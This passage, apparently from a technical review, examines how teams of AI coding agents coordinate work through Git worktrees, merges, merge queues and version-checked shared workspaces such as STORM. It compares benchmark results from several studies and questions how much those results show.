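That balance depends on how often one agent succeeds, so a solo attempt is probably a better choice with newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the single agent that Liu and colleagues tested passed 66.4% of a library's tests on average, compared with 53.1% for Sonnet 4.5 in Geng and Neubig's experiments. The balance also depends on recognising success. A library's tests show when to stop, but a paper has no such signal, so someone would have to judge whether the first attempt was good enough.

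### What the artifact has to provide

Geng and Neubig acknowledge that software suits this method unusually well because it has version control, clear boundaries between parts and tests that anyone can run, a combination few other shared artifacts have.

Versioning matters because a merge needs two changed copies and the version they came from. Git handles program code and plain text well, but it can't combine two edits to an image or a typical word-processor file, so someone has to choose one version and redo the other edit. A running system, such as a production database or a cluster of live services, is even harder to isolate because a worktree copies only files. *KISS Sorcar*'s assistant works directly on the user's files if they aren't in a Git repository or if the repository has no commits yet. This keeps the assistant usable, but leaves those files with neither isolation nor a Git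 history to recover from.

The parts also need to be separable enough that engineers can work for a while without seeing each other's changes. Lin and colleagues tested a mathematics reference book with six chapters and four appendices that referred to each other throughout. When agents wrote the appendices in parallel, the whole book was produced at 34–41 words per second. When one agent wrote them in order, the rate rose to 45–51 because there was less to reconcile. The parts of a legal contract or a philosophical argument may depend on each other more like the appendices than the chapters.

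Finally, the team needs a check that it can run before a merge, though this doesn't have to be a unit test. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Arbor, a system in which agents try research ideas on separate branches. Arbor merges a branch only if its score on a held-out test beats the best so far. The agents doing the work are told never to run that test, and the merge tool runs it in a fresh worktree so that it measures the right copy of the code. Because the score must improve, Arbor would reject a reorganisation that left it unchanged, even if later improvements depended on that reorganisation.

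Checks can miss mistakes in cases they don't cover. In one of Lyu, Yin and Zhang's runs, an agent rebuilding a compiler added a rule that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. The agent then ran 27 checks and missed the mistake because they all used one-line programs. Commit0 avoids much of this problem by letting engineers run the tests that will decide their score. On an ordinary project, engineers who write their own checks could pass all of them and still merge a mistake like this.

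Geng and Neubig didn't test CAID without the check, so it is unclear how much the check contributes to the results. Claude gained about as much on the papers, where there was often no test suite to run, as on the libraries. But the judge for the papers read the code without running it, so the gain on the papers may include merged programs that don't work.

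## What merging detects and what it misses

When agents work on separate branches, their changes first come together at the merge, so the team relies on the merge to reveal conflicts. Git's merge compares lines of text, so it detects overlapping edits but doesn't check whether the combined program works.

### How a three-way merge works

A merge uses the two changed versions of each file, A and B, and their common ancestor O, the last version the branches shared. If a line appears in A but not in B, Git needs O to determine whether one agent added it or the other deleted it. Git stores complete snapshots, so it reconstructs each side's changes by comparing that side with O, as *Merging with diff3* (2017) explains.

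The standard method comes from diff3, a Unix program from 1988. Khanna, Kunal and Pierce, in *A Formal Investigation of Diff3*, set it out roughly like this:

1. Match as many lines as possible between O and A, keeping them in order, then do the same for O and B.
2. Divide the file into regions. Where the lines match in all three versions, the region is stable. Whatever lies between two stable regions is unstable.
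3. In each unstable region, see which side differs from O. If only one does, take its version. If both do, and they differ from each other, report a textual conflict.

When both sides have made exactly the same change, Git keeps one copy of it.

Suppose the toy shop gains a file, `gateway.py`, that takes payments through a bank:

```
def charge(cents, timeout):            # timeout in seconds
    return send(cents, wait=timeout)

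def receipt(order):
    return render(order.items)
```

Agent A has to convert timeouts from seconds to milliseconds. It updates the comment and the only existing call, in `checkout.py`, and divides the timeout by 1,000 before passing it to `send`, which still expects seconds. On another branch, agent B reads the old comment and adds a function called `pay`, which gives the bank 30 seconds to respond.

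| Region of `gateway.py` | Agent A's branch | Agent B's branch | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `charge` | now expects milliseconds | unchanged | A's version |
| `receipt` | unchanged | unchanged | as before |
| end of the file | unchanged | adds `pay`, which calls `charge` with `timeout=30` | B's version |

No region changed on both sides, so Git reports a clean merge. But `pay` now gives the bank 0.03 seconds to answer, so most payments will probably fail.

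Git can also report conflicts between compatible edits. Edits to neighbouring lines conflict because no unchanged line separates them. Even distant edits can conflict if the file is repetitive. In an example from Khanna and colleagues, one person adds a pair of lines at the top of a file made of identical pairs, while another replaces the last pair. The matching step can treat the new pair as an addition at the bottom, where it conflicts with the other edit. They proved that this cannot happen with one edit at each end if an unchanged line occurs exactly once in each version. Most source files have such lines, so agents that agree on separate line ranges will nearly always avoid textual conflicts.

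Git compares only the latest version of each branch with their common ancestor, so a merge can restore a change that an agent deliberately undid. If two agents make the same fix on separate branches and one later reverts it after finding it harmful, the merged file will still contain the fix. Git's manual says that some people find this confusing.

### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish three layers of conflict. Small changes to the timeout example produce each of them:

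| Conflict | What the agents do | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Both edit the line that calls `send` | The merge |
| Build | A renames the parameter `timeout_ms`, while B's call still uses `timeout` | A compiler or type checker, run on the merged code |
| Semantic | A changes the unit but keeps the name | A test of the merged code in which `pay` calls the real `charge` and a simulated bank takes a second to answer |

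Python doesn't check argument names before it runs a program, so without a type checker the build conflict would go unnoticed until the program called `pay`.

The merged code may pass every existing test despite the semantic conflict. A's test might call `charge` with 30,000, while B's test replaces `charge` with a stand-in and checks that it receives 30. Both tests pass before and after the merge. To catch the conflict, the team needs a test that runs B's code with A's version of `charge`, which neither agent had a reason to write.

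Some semantic conflicts involve no change to any name, type or unit. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that reads prices from a database. One agent adds an in-memory cache of prices and makes the existing update function clear the old entry. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. After the merge, a customer can still see a price of 100 when the price in the database is 80. The rule that every update must clear the cache exists only on the first agent's branch.

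Structured merge tools could remove some false alarms because they compare classes and functions as parts of a tree. For instance, they can accept two methods that two people added in the same place, an example from *MergirafSemi* (2026). But they would also merge the timeout changes. *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018) notes that no structured technique guarantees freedom from semantic conflicts.

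Merging by behaviour long predates coding agents. In 1989, Susan Horwitz, Jan Prins and Thomas Reps proposed a method in *Integrating Non-Interfering Versions of Programs* that builds a dependence graph for each of the three versions, showing which statements affect which others, and merges the graphs into a fourth. The two sides interfere if something one of them changed would compute a different result in the merged program than on its own branch. In the timeout example, B's new call would lead to a division by 1,000 that wasn't on B's branch. A later extension by Binkley, Horwitz and Reps, which handles programs with function calls, could flag this.

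*Using Information Flow to estimate interference between developers same method contributions* (2024) explains why this never became an everyday tool. Building a graph of the whole program for every version scales badly, and the paper reports no known merge tool of this kind that people could use. Interference also isn't always a mistake. If A had made `charge` more reliable, B's new call would behave differently after the merge, but the change would be an improvement.

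### How often agents' pull requests conflict

Xu and colleagues measured textual conflicts in public repositories. They started from 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 2,807 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds of them. For 79.4% of the pull requests, another agent's pull request was open in the same repository at the same time.

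They then sampled 747 pairs of pull requests that had been open together, fetched both branches and ran Git's three-way merge. This worked for 716 pairs:

| | Pairs | Conflicts | Conflict rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the same agent product | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| From different products | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

Git classed 57.6% of the conflicts as two edits to the same part of a file. In 26.8%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted or moved, and in 15.1% both had created a file with the same name. Source code made up 84.4% of the affected files.

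The difference between the two rates is weaker evidence than it looks. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) revisits the data. In the 60 repositories that had a usable pair of each kind, the rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078), and the researchers no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts.

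The follow-up also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two pull requests changed no files in common. Suppose one branch left main on Monday and the other on Friday. Their common ancestor is Monday's version, so the merge treats everything other people added to main between those days as part of the second branch. The first branch can then conflict with changes the second agent didn't make. Subramanian and colleagues managed to rebuild 48 of these 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly.

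Counting only conflicts where the pull requests shared a file lowers the rate across the whole sample from 23% to 12%, so nearly half of the conflicts may have come from out-of-date branches rather than from two agents editing the same thing. Xu and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound because they didn't look for build or semantic conflicts. That is reasonable for conflicts of every kind, but the rates probably overstate how often two agents' own edits conflict textually.

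The sample also gives each repository about the same weight, but ten very active repositories account for 91.4% of all the pairs, so it describes a typical repository better than a typical pair. The data are old, and all the projects were open source.

In a larger study, *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated 107,026 merges of single pull requests into the main branch and found conflicts in 27.7%. The rate ranged from 15.2% for GitHub Copilot to 31.9% for Codex. It also rose with the size of the change, from 9.9% for pull requests that changed about two lines to nearly 30% for those that changed about 25, and then levelled off. The study covered only unmerged pull requests. Some may have remained unmerged because of a conflict, so the rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower.

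Agents' changes may not need manual merging much more often than people's do. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual intervention, although that study counted merges rather than pull requests.

Semantic conflicts are much harder to count. Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on each patch alone and on both combined, and counted interference only when a test passed with each patch alone but failed with both. When agents running a GPT-5-class model redid 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework, one of 834 runs showed interference. Interference appeared in 97% of runs on 36 tasks in which a script changed a Django function while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used it.

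Neither figure measures how often interference occurs in ordinary parallel work. The real changes had already passed human review, and the researchers discarded pairs with textual conflicts. The constructed tasks forced the agent to call a function that was about to change. Together, the results suggest that interference is almost certain when an agent relies on an interface that someone else is changing, but they don't show how often that happens before review.

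Grading can create false semantic conflicts. Xia and colleagues at first tested each patch alone with only its own task's tests, but tested the merged patches with both tasks' tests. If one patch by itself broke a test for the other task, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. Nearly all the interference in the real changes disappeared when they corrected this and removed the agents' edits to test files.

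### Why late discovery is expensive

If someone notices the timeout error soon after B writes `pay`, they can fix it by changing 30 to 30,000. Suppose instead that both branches continue for several more tasks. B adds a rule that doubles the timeout after each failure and a settings page where shopkeepers enter seconds. A adds logs and alerts in milliseconds. Each branch is internally consistent and has tests that confirm its own assumption about the unit. Someone now has to choose one unit and rework much of the other branch, including any settings that shopkeepers have already saved.

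Finding where two branches disagree may not be enough to repair them. Chacón Sartori also had a third agent combine two agents' clashing halves of one class. The result passed 30 of 31 tests when the third agent had the full specification, but only two when it had just a report that correctly listed the clashing fields. This evidence comes from a single class, but it fits the idea that a late repair is a design decision that requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

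Many textual conflicts are easier to resolve. Subramanian and colleagues looked at 1,469 conflicting passages from pull requests that projects had eventually merged. In 76.2% of them, the final text was exactly one side's version or both versions joined together. The other 23.8% needed something new. Reaching 76.2% would require always picking the right option, however, and always taking the later pull request's version matched the final text in only 49.6% of cases.

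CAID's rule requires the engineer whose commit conflicts to resolve the conflict, but doesn't specify how. In *AI agent collisions*, the developer Hall (2026) advises establishing what each agent was trying to protect before choosing a fix. Hall warns that asking agents to reconcile each other's changes often produces a third implementation that nobody wanted.

### Merging often and testing the combination

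Yuriy Brun and colleagues developed early conflict detection for human teams in work published in 2011 and 2013. Their method speculatively merged developers' unfinished work in the background, so that people learned about a conflict before it reached the shared repository.

Checking for textual conflicts now takes almost no time. Subramanian and colleagues found that a trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds on a local copy. Twenty open branches make 190 pairs, so checking them all would take about four seconds at that speed. They also built a model to predict which pairs would conflict, and checking the third of pairs it ranked riskiest found 81% of textual conflicts. But they recommend checking every pair when the check is this fast. Prediction might help with slower checks, such as full test runs.

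Frequent merging shortens the time during which two branches can build on incompatible assumptions, but it doesn't detect the incompatibility. If B pulls A's change into its branch an hour later, Git still reports no conflict, and B will discover the problem only by noticing that `charge` has changed or by running a test that fails.

Testing the combined code can turn up conflicts of this kind early. In a run that Lyu, Yin and Zhang describe, a GPT-6.1 Sol sub-agent called another sub-agent's module with an argument it didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third sub-agent repaired the module. Testing each part separately could have missed this. Testing branches in pairs can also miss conflicts, because three changes can fail together even when every two of them work together.

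### Merge queues

A merge queue does this testing before every merge. It takes finished branches in order, combines each with the latest main branch and any accepted changes ahead of it, and merges it only if the tests pass. If A's timeout change is ahead of B's `pay`, the queue tests `pay` with the new `charge`.

The queue can process changes only as fast as it can test them. *Worse Together* (2026) includes a scenario in which four pull requests need 130 minutes on a test machine, but only 105 minutes remain before a release. The best plan is to merge three and drop the fourth. Adding agents makes the queue longer, and so can a dedicated integrator. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, removed that role from its large agent teams for this reason.

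A queue also catches only the problems that its tests detect. For *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 581 pull requests for copies of 18 real repositories. Some broke each other, some worked only as a group, and others depended on another pull request. The ordinary tests missed 12% to 42% of these relations, depending on the repository, while hidden tests could detect them. A simple queue that merged whatever passed the ordinary tests scored zero for delivering a safe combination across a whole queue of pull requests.

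Language models that could plan which changes to merge did only a little better. GPT-5.4 scored highest on that measure, at 13%. Across six models, 226 of 324 runs merged something unsafe, and only eight handled a whole queue exactly right. Scores on a more lenient measure rose by 22 to 50 points when Xiong and colleagues gave the models the true relations between the pull requests. Because the relations were planted, these numbers don't show how often ordinary queues fail, but they do suggest that much of the difficulty is finding out which changes affect each other.

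### Comparing intentions before coding

Agents could instead say what they intend to change before they start, so that software can look for overlaps. Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, tested this on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, half of which had known conflicts. DeepSeek V4 Pro declared which parts of which files each feature would need, and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. Nikolaev ran each pair three times under four policies:

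| Policy | Pairs that passed | Runs done one after the other | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents in parallel | 23.3% | 0% | 134 seconds |
| Take turns if any declared areas overlap | 50.0% | 96.7% | 188 seconds |
| Reserve only the definite areas, add others when needed, block undeclared edits | 22.2% | 40.0% | 172 seconds |
| Always take turns | 50.0% | 100% | 181 seconds |

Comparing all the declared areas more than doubled the success rate, but only because the agents almost always took turns. They did so even in 93.3% of the runs with no known conflict. Making every pair take turns worked equally well and was slightly faster.

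The more selective policy failed because agents needed to edit places they hadn't declared, which led the software to block 46 of 90 runs. In 45 of them, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong part of it. Letting agents amend their declarations as they work might prevent many of these blocks, though Nikolaev hasn't tested this. The 30 pairs came from only seven tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

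Predictions of overlap from task descriptions alone are also imperfect. Subramanian and colleagues gave a language model the titles and descriptions of two pull requests and asked whether both would change any of the same files. It scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A separate simulation on past pull requests delayed work that a simple predictor flagged as likely to overlap. This avoided a median of 91.7% of the overlaps but made the work take 65% longer overall. Perfect prediction would have avoided every overlap and taken 33% longer, while doing the tasks one at a time would have taken 167% longer.

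Agents can conflict without editing the same file, so Hall recommends that they declare interfaces and shared resources as well as files, and update the declaration when the work grows. Agent A would then declare that it was changing the unit `charge` expects, and Agent B would declare that it was going to call `charge`.

A short, accurate message about the other change can help a great deal. When Xia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 such a message, 82% of the runs on the constructed Django tasks succeeded. Messages helped the pairs in CooperBench much less, but Xia and colleagues could describe a change that was already complete, which is an advantage that a working team lacks. They haven't tested messages that agents write while the work is in progress.

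## Checking every write in a shared workspace

Merging reveals a conflict only after two agents have finished their branches, and declarations made in advance miss edits that agents didn't foresee. Software can also check each write as an agent makes it, while the agent still has the reasons for the change in its context. Liu and colleagues built STORM around such a check, which they adapted from optimistic concurrency control, a database method.

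### The database method

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that should take effect together. Around 1980, most databases used locks to keep simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other. In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) argued that locking always adds overhead but may help only in the worst case. If two processes each pick one of a database's n records at random, they will pick the same one only about once in every n transactions.

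Kung and Robinson's transactions start without asking permission. Each one reads whatever it needs but writes only to private copies. When it has finished, the database checks whether anyone else has changed what it read. In the simplest version, transaction j passes if:

Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅ for every transaction i that committed after j began

Here Wᵢ is what transaction i wrote and Rⱼ is what transaction j read. If j passes, the database publishes all of j's private copies together. If j fails, the database discards them and j starts again.

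This works well when conflicts are rare and restarting takes little work. For a large index with 10,000 bottom-level pages, Kung and Robinson calculated that one insertion would force another to restart less than 0.07% of the time. A transaction could still fail repeatedly, which they called starvation. They proposed locking the whole database while that transaction ran once more.

Restarts make agents repeat a lot of work. In the earlier illustration, agent A had only a 5% chance of making 50 writes before another agent changed something it relied on. If A had to start over after each such change, it would need about 20 attempts on average. If A re-read its files before each write and redid only the stale writes, it would need about 53 writes instead of 50.

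The canary experiment shows how much time a full restart can waste. Lyu and colleagues ran it with textbook optimistic control. Agent B began by listing the whole cluster, so each of agent A's three repairs changed something B had read. B had to discard about 32 seconds of work, and the pair took 63.7 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents worked one after the other.

### How STORM checks a write

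STORM keeps a version number for each file. The number starts at 1 and rises by one with every accepted write. When an engineer opens a file in STORM's editor, STORM adds the file and its version to that engineer's read snapshot, S. It accepts a write only if:

observed version of g = current version of g, for every file g in S

The rule covers the file the engineer is changing and every other file the engineer has read. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a narrower check that covers only the file being changed. This prevents lost updates but doesn't detect changes to other files that the new code depends on.

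Suppose two engineers are working on the five-file shop and every file is at version 1. Engineer 1 is writing `invoice.py` and engineer 2 is writing `orders.py`.

| Write | Versions the engineer has read | Current versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 2 edits `cart.py` so that `total` returns `None` for an empty cart | `cart.py` 1, `stock.py` 1, `orders.py` 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Accepted, and `cart.py` moves to 2 |
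| Engineer 1 writes `invoice.py`, expecting 0 for an empty cart | `prices.py` 1, `cart.py` 1, `invoice.py` 1 | 1, 2, 1 | Rejected |
| Engineer 1 re-reads `cart.py` and writes an `invoice.py` that handles `None` | `prices.py` 1, `cart.py` 2, `invoice.py` 1 | 1, 2, 1 | Accepted, and `invoice.py` moves to 2 |

Git would have merged the first two writes without a warning, because they are in different files.

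When STORM rejects a write, it sends the current content of the target file and a list of the other files that have changed, with their old and new version numbers. Engineer 1 would learn that `cart.py` had gone from version 1 to version 2 but would have to open it to see what changed. If the target file itself has changed, STORM also sends the differences. In the earlier lost-update example, agent B would see agent A's faster `parse_price` and could add its own fix without erasing it.

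Two engineers who keep editing the same file could keep causing each other's writes to be rejected. To prevent this, STORM briefly reserves the target file for an engineer after a rejection. This lock is much smaller than Kung and Robinson's and doesn't cover the other files in the snapshot, so another change to `cart.py` could still cause a second rejection.

STORM also gives a weaker guarantee than Kung and Robinson's database method, which publishes all of a transaction's writes together. STORM publishes each file as soon as it accepts the write, so an engineer who renames a function across three files exposes a half-renamed program to everyone else. But engineers can see each other's progress, and after a rejection they redo one edit instead of a whole task.

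Version numbers reveal that a file has changed but not why. STORM's engineers can't message each other, so the prompt requires a short comment above every block they add or change:

```
# engineer_2: return None so that orders can spot an empty cart
def total(items):
```

Engineers must also preserve other engineers' comments and the code below them, unless their own task requires a change. The comments therefore both explain the code and mark who is responsible for it.

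### Results for three models

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a single agent and with their own version of Geng and Neubig's worktree team. Both teams had up to four engineers for the Commit0-Lite libraries and two for the PaperBench papers.

| Model | Method | Libraries, macro | Libraries, weighted | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One agent | 66.4 | 20.7 | 68.7 |
| | Worktrees | 63.8 | 24.6 | 72.7 |
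| | STORM | 82.5 | 46.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | One agent | 75.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| | Worktrees | 57.4 | 16.7 | 51.6 |
| | STORM | 70.5 | 61.4 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | One agent | 65.2 | 26.8 | 62.9 |
| | Worktrees | 44.0 | 18.5 | 55.8 |
| | STORM | 63.2 | 32.3 | 66.5 |

With every model, STORM had the best weighted rate on the libraries and the best score on the papers. It had the best macro rate only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Qwen and DeepSeek, it did better than a single agent on large libraries but slightly worse on the average library.

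STORM's advantage over worktrees with Claude is fairly solid. It did better on 11 of the 16 libraries, tied on four and did slightly worse on one. A two-sided paired t-test on the 16 differences gives a p-value of about 0.01. Its 16-point advantage over a single agent is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.11. STORM did better on seven libraries and tied on eight, but on chardet, which detects the character encoding of text, the pass rate fell from 99.7% with a single agent to 22.1% with STORM.

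Qwen's results appear to contain copying errors. STORM and the worktree team have the same score, cost and time on jinja, and the worktree team has the same cost and time on chardet as on cachetools. STORM's listed score on jinja is zero. If the true score were above about 77%, STORM would also beat the single agent on Qwen's macro rate.

STORM's agents did more work than those in the other setups. With Claude, STORM cost about $18 per library, compared with $13 for worktrees and $4 for a single agent. It took 49 minutes on average, while worktrees took 32 and the single agent took 24. Liu and colleagues describe STORM as more efficient than worktrees because they divide cost and time by the weighted score. STORM did score more points per dollar, but some of its higher score may come from the extra work.

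The highest scores in the abstract, 87.6 for the libraries and 78.2 for the papers, come from combining STORM with a single agent. For the libraries, Liu and colleagues count a test as passed if either run passed it. The combined library score shows that the two methods pass some different tests, but no single version of the code achieved it.

With Claude, STORM beat worktrees by only 1.4 points on the papers, and that lead depends on one paper about a method called LBCS, where STORM scored 95.6 and the worktree team scored 46.7. Without that paper, worktrees would be ahead by about one point. Liu and colleagues note that worktrees did well where tasks divided cleanly into separate files. On a paper about sample-specific masks, for example, worktrees scored 98.2 and STORM scored 72.8.

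Liu and colleagues also grouped the libraries by coupling, a measure of how much the engineers' tasks depended on each other. These are the results for Claude:

| Coupling | One agent | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.7 | 82.1 | 97.7 |
| Medium | 81.6 | 89.0 | 94.4 |
| High | 59.5 | 36.3 | 70.9 |

Worktrees beat a single agent in the first two groups, but their performance fell sharply in the third, which fits the idea that isolation is risky when the parts depend heavily on each other. However, the coupling measure is based partly on how often the manager rejected work, so a library could end up in the high-coupling group because the team did badly on it. The table therefore can't establish that coupling caused the failures.

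### Is it the check or the comments?

Liu and colleagues also ran STORM with Claude but without the intent comments. Together with their test of soft isolation, this gives three of the four combinations needed to separate the two mechanisms:

| Shared workspace | No intent comments | Intent comments |
|---|---|---|
| No version check | 65.4 macro, 24.0 weighted | Not tested |
| Version check | 70.9 macro, 26.6 weighted | 82.5 macro, 46.2 weighted |

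The version check alone seems to have added little. Adding it to a shared workspace raised the macro rate by 5.5 points and the weighted rate by 2.6, and adding the comments raised them by a further 11.6 and 19.6. Without comments, STORM's weighted rate was almost the same as the worktree team's 24.6.

Comments might work nearly as well without the check, or they might need it, because an engineer who has read an outdated file has also read outdated comments, and a rejection prompts the engineer to look again. Testing soft isolation with comments would help settle this. The comparison is also uncertain because Liu and colleagues report only averages for it. Since babel and jinja have so many tests, better luck on those two could produce much of the difference in the weighted rate.

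Still, the comments could plausibly help. In CooperBench, agents often ignored what their partners told them and had no way to verify it. A STORM comment sits directly above the code it describes, so an engineer can read both together. The instruction to preserve that code may also prevent some damage even if nobody learns anything from the comment.

Liu and colleagues' case study of jinja supports the version check less than it first appears to. In the worktree run, four engineers worked separately, and the connections around `utils.py` became visible only at the merge. The manager rejected one engineer's work because of a conflict, and the engineer had to redo it. In the STORM run mentioned earlier, the manager planned around the connections from the start, and that part of the run needed no write-time rejections. A manager using worktrees could have made the same plan.

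It is also unclear how often the version check rejected an edit, or how many of those rejections prevented a mistake. Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 91.8% for worktrees and 81.2% for STORM with four engineers, and 67.1% for STORM with up to eight. They attribute STORM's lower rates to a stricter consistency filter, but the rates cover the manager's reviews of submitted work, not individual edits. There were about four such reviews per worktree run and six per four-engineer STORM run.

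A separate experiment also found that sharing a workspace was less useful than coordinating within it. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote a financial ledger program, which a language model graded from 0 to 1. A single agent averaged 0.544, and two agents in a shared workspace averaged 0.575. Adding instructions to collaborate raised the average to 0.588, and adding tools for claiming files and posting messages raised it to 0.669. The last increase could be due to chance, since only seven runs had the instructions without the tools.

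### Why the two studies disagree about worktrees

Geng and Neubig found that a worktree team with Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat a single agent by 6.0 points on the libraries. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the worktree team scored 2.6 points below the single agent. The studies largely agree on the papers, where worktree teams beat a single agent by about four points with both Claude and Qwen, although they lost by seven points with DeepSeek.

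Two libraries, chardet and pyjwt, account for the reversal with Claude. The single agent passed 99.7% of the tests on chardet and 100% on pyjwt, while the worktree team passed 0.3% and 5.8%. On the other 14 libraries, the worktree team averaged 72.5% and the single agent 61.7%, a bigger advantage for the team than Geng and Neubig found.

The failure on chardet may have come from dividing the library among several agents. All three newer models passed 99.7% of its tests working alone, but STORM's teams passed only 22.1%, 38.8% and 1.3%. Geng and Neubig's worktree team also did badly on it, but their single agent with the older Claude model did little better, so that comparison was only weak evidence against worktrees.

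The pyjwt result looks more like a broken run. Geng and Neubig's worktree team passed 62.2% of the same tests with an older model. Liu and colleagues' team stopped in under 11 minutes after spending $2.2, less than the single agent spent on solving the whole library. Working through many merge conflicts would probably have taken more time and money. One faulty file that prevented the package from loading could have caused nearly all the tests to fail, but this is a guess.

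DeepSeek's worktree results raise similar doubts. On two small libraries, deprecated and wcwidth, the team passed only 9.9% and 2.6% of the tests after spending about 30 cents on each. The voluptuous library is scored as zero but has no recorded cost or time. Geng and Neubig's teams passed every test on deprecated with all three of their models, so worktrees alone can't explain DeepSeek's low score on that library.

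The models account for some of the disagreement. Between the two studies, the single agent's average rose by 13.3 points and the worktree team's by 4.7. A stronger single agent leaves less for a team to add, and each failed merge sets the team back further by comparison.

Liu and colleagues' version of the worktree team may also have been weaker than the original. Geng and Neubig's manager merges each branch as soon as it is ready, while Liu and colleagues describe a baseline that merges after the engineers have finished, with at most one retry per task. If their engineers worked apart for longer, they had more time to build on incompatible assumptions. Both studies used the same agent toolkit and similar iteration limits, so those are unlikely to explain the difference.

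Neither study reports repeat runs for its main comparison. Geng and Neubig's two runs on minitorch differed by about 26 points, so a few unlucky runs could easily reverse a difference of two or three points between averages. The worktree team's deficit with Claude is about a quarter of its standard error, so it is not evidence that worktrees are worse than a single agent.

Liu also has a possible conflict of interest through an affiliation with Cortices AI, which describes its product as mission control for AI agents. Liu's team implemented the baseline that its own system beat. Geng and Neubig likewise tested a system they had designed. Liu and colleagues have published their code, so an independent group could run both systems several times with the same model.

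Soft isolation and worktrees gave similar results. Soft isolation was 1.6 points ahead here and three points behind in Geng and Neubig's experiment, and neither gap is convincing evidence that one method is better. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two methods fail in different ways. Engineers in a shared folder ignore their instructions and overwrite each other's work, while engineers in separate worktrees make incompatible choices that the merge can't repair. That could produce similar averages, but they didn't test the explanation. They also didn't try soft isolation on the papers, where Geng and Neubig found the clearest advantage for worktrees.

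STORM's advantage over worktrees probably doesn't depend entirely on bad baseline runs, since with Claude it is still 13.6 points without pyjwt, down from 18.7. But several of the baseline's failures are unexplained, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Edits and reads outside the check

STORM checks edits made in its own editor but not those made on the command line, where an engineer can change a file with the text-editing command `sed` or a short Python script. STORM detects these changes afterwards by comparing the files but can't prevent them. It also doesn't coordinate commands, so two engineers could run a formatting program over the same files at once.

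The check also relies on a complete record of what each agent has read. In the earlier rename example, agent B renamed `f_A` before agent A wrote `main.py`, so STORM would reject A's write. Now suppose B searches the repository from the command line and finds no calls to `f_A`. A then writes `main.py`, which calls `f_A`, and B renames the function afterward. If B has opened only `utils.py` in the editor, its snapshot of that file is still current, so STORM accepts the rename and `main.py` breaks. Kung and Robinson's rule would catch this if B's read set included every file it had searched.

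Recording everything an agent relies on is difficult. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) tried to reconstruct read sets from the web requests agents made for shared information. With GPT-4o-mini, the requests in a step covered only 26.1% of the shared information the agent referred to in that step. A record of the whole session, like the one STORM keeps for its editor, covers much more, but Khan estimates that even this would capture less than 70% of what the agents used.

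A check on writes also can't catch a decision that an agent passes on without writing anything. In 3% of sessions on the ticket-handling task in Khan's earlier experiments with GPT-4o, an agent read a ticket and handed its judgement to another agent while a third was updating the ticket. The first agent never wrote to the shared state, so the system had nothing to validate. A STORM manager could cause the same problem by reading a file and then giving instructions based on it.

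### Harmless changes and incompatible designs

STORM's versions apply to whole files, so it rejects many harmless edits. If one engineer changes `parse_price` while another is working on `format_price` in the same file, the second engineer's write fails even though the functions don't affect each other. Engineers may have to take turns editing files that everyone needs, such as `__init__.py`. Liu and colleagues suggest tracking smaller sections, but the software would then have to follow each section as edits above it shift its line numbers.

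Even finer-grained versions wouldn't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of check on 16 database operations, such as promoting a saved snapshot to live use. A version check blocked 80% of the operations attempted after harmless changes. That percentage depends on how many of the test changes touched the record being checked, so it doesn't predict the rate for code. A check on the facts that made each operation safe blocked no operations after harmless changes. It also caught every dangerous change that those facts covered, but missed all five hazards outside them.

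For `invoice.py`, the relevant fact might be that `total` returns a number for an empty cart. A test can check this, but only if somebody thinks to write it. The main advantage of a version check is that nobody has to identify such facts in advance.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the software should store the version numbers itself. When it relied on numbers written by the models, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. The models were small, and one wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. STORM has engineers declare a version but also checks the snapshot it keeps for them, which should avoid most of this problem.

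Two agents can both read current files and still make incompatible choices. In STORM's failed runs, many tests failed because the code returned the wrong result, lacked a required function or used the wrong type, even though STORM had accepted the edits as up to date. Cursor also tried optimistic concurrency control in its large agent teams and found that it wasn't enough without a better way to divide the work.

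Preserving every contribution can even make a shared text less coherent. In another of Khan's experiments, several agents wrote to a single shared text. A language model judged the result contradictory in every case with the check on, and in 85.6% of cases when later writes could erase earlier ones. The check had preserved all the agents' contributions, including those that contradicted each other.

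## Merging every edit automatically

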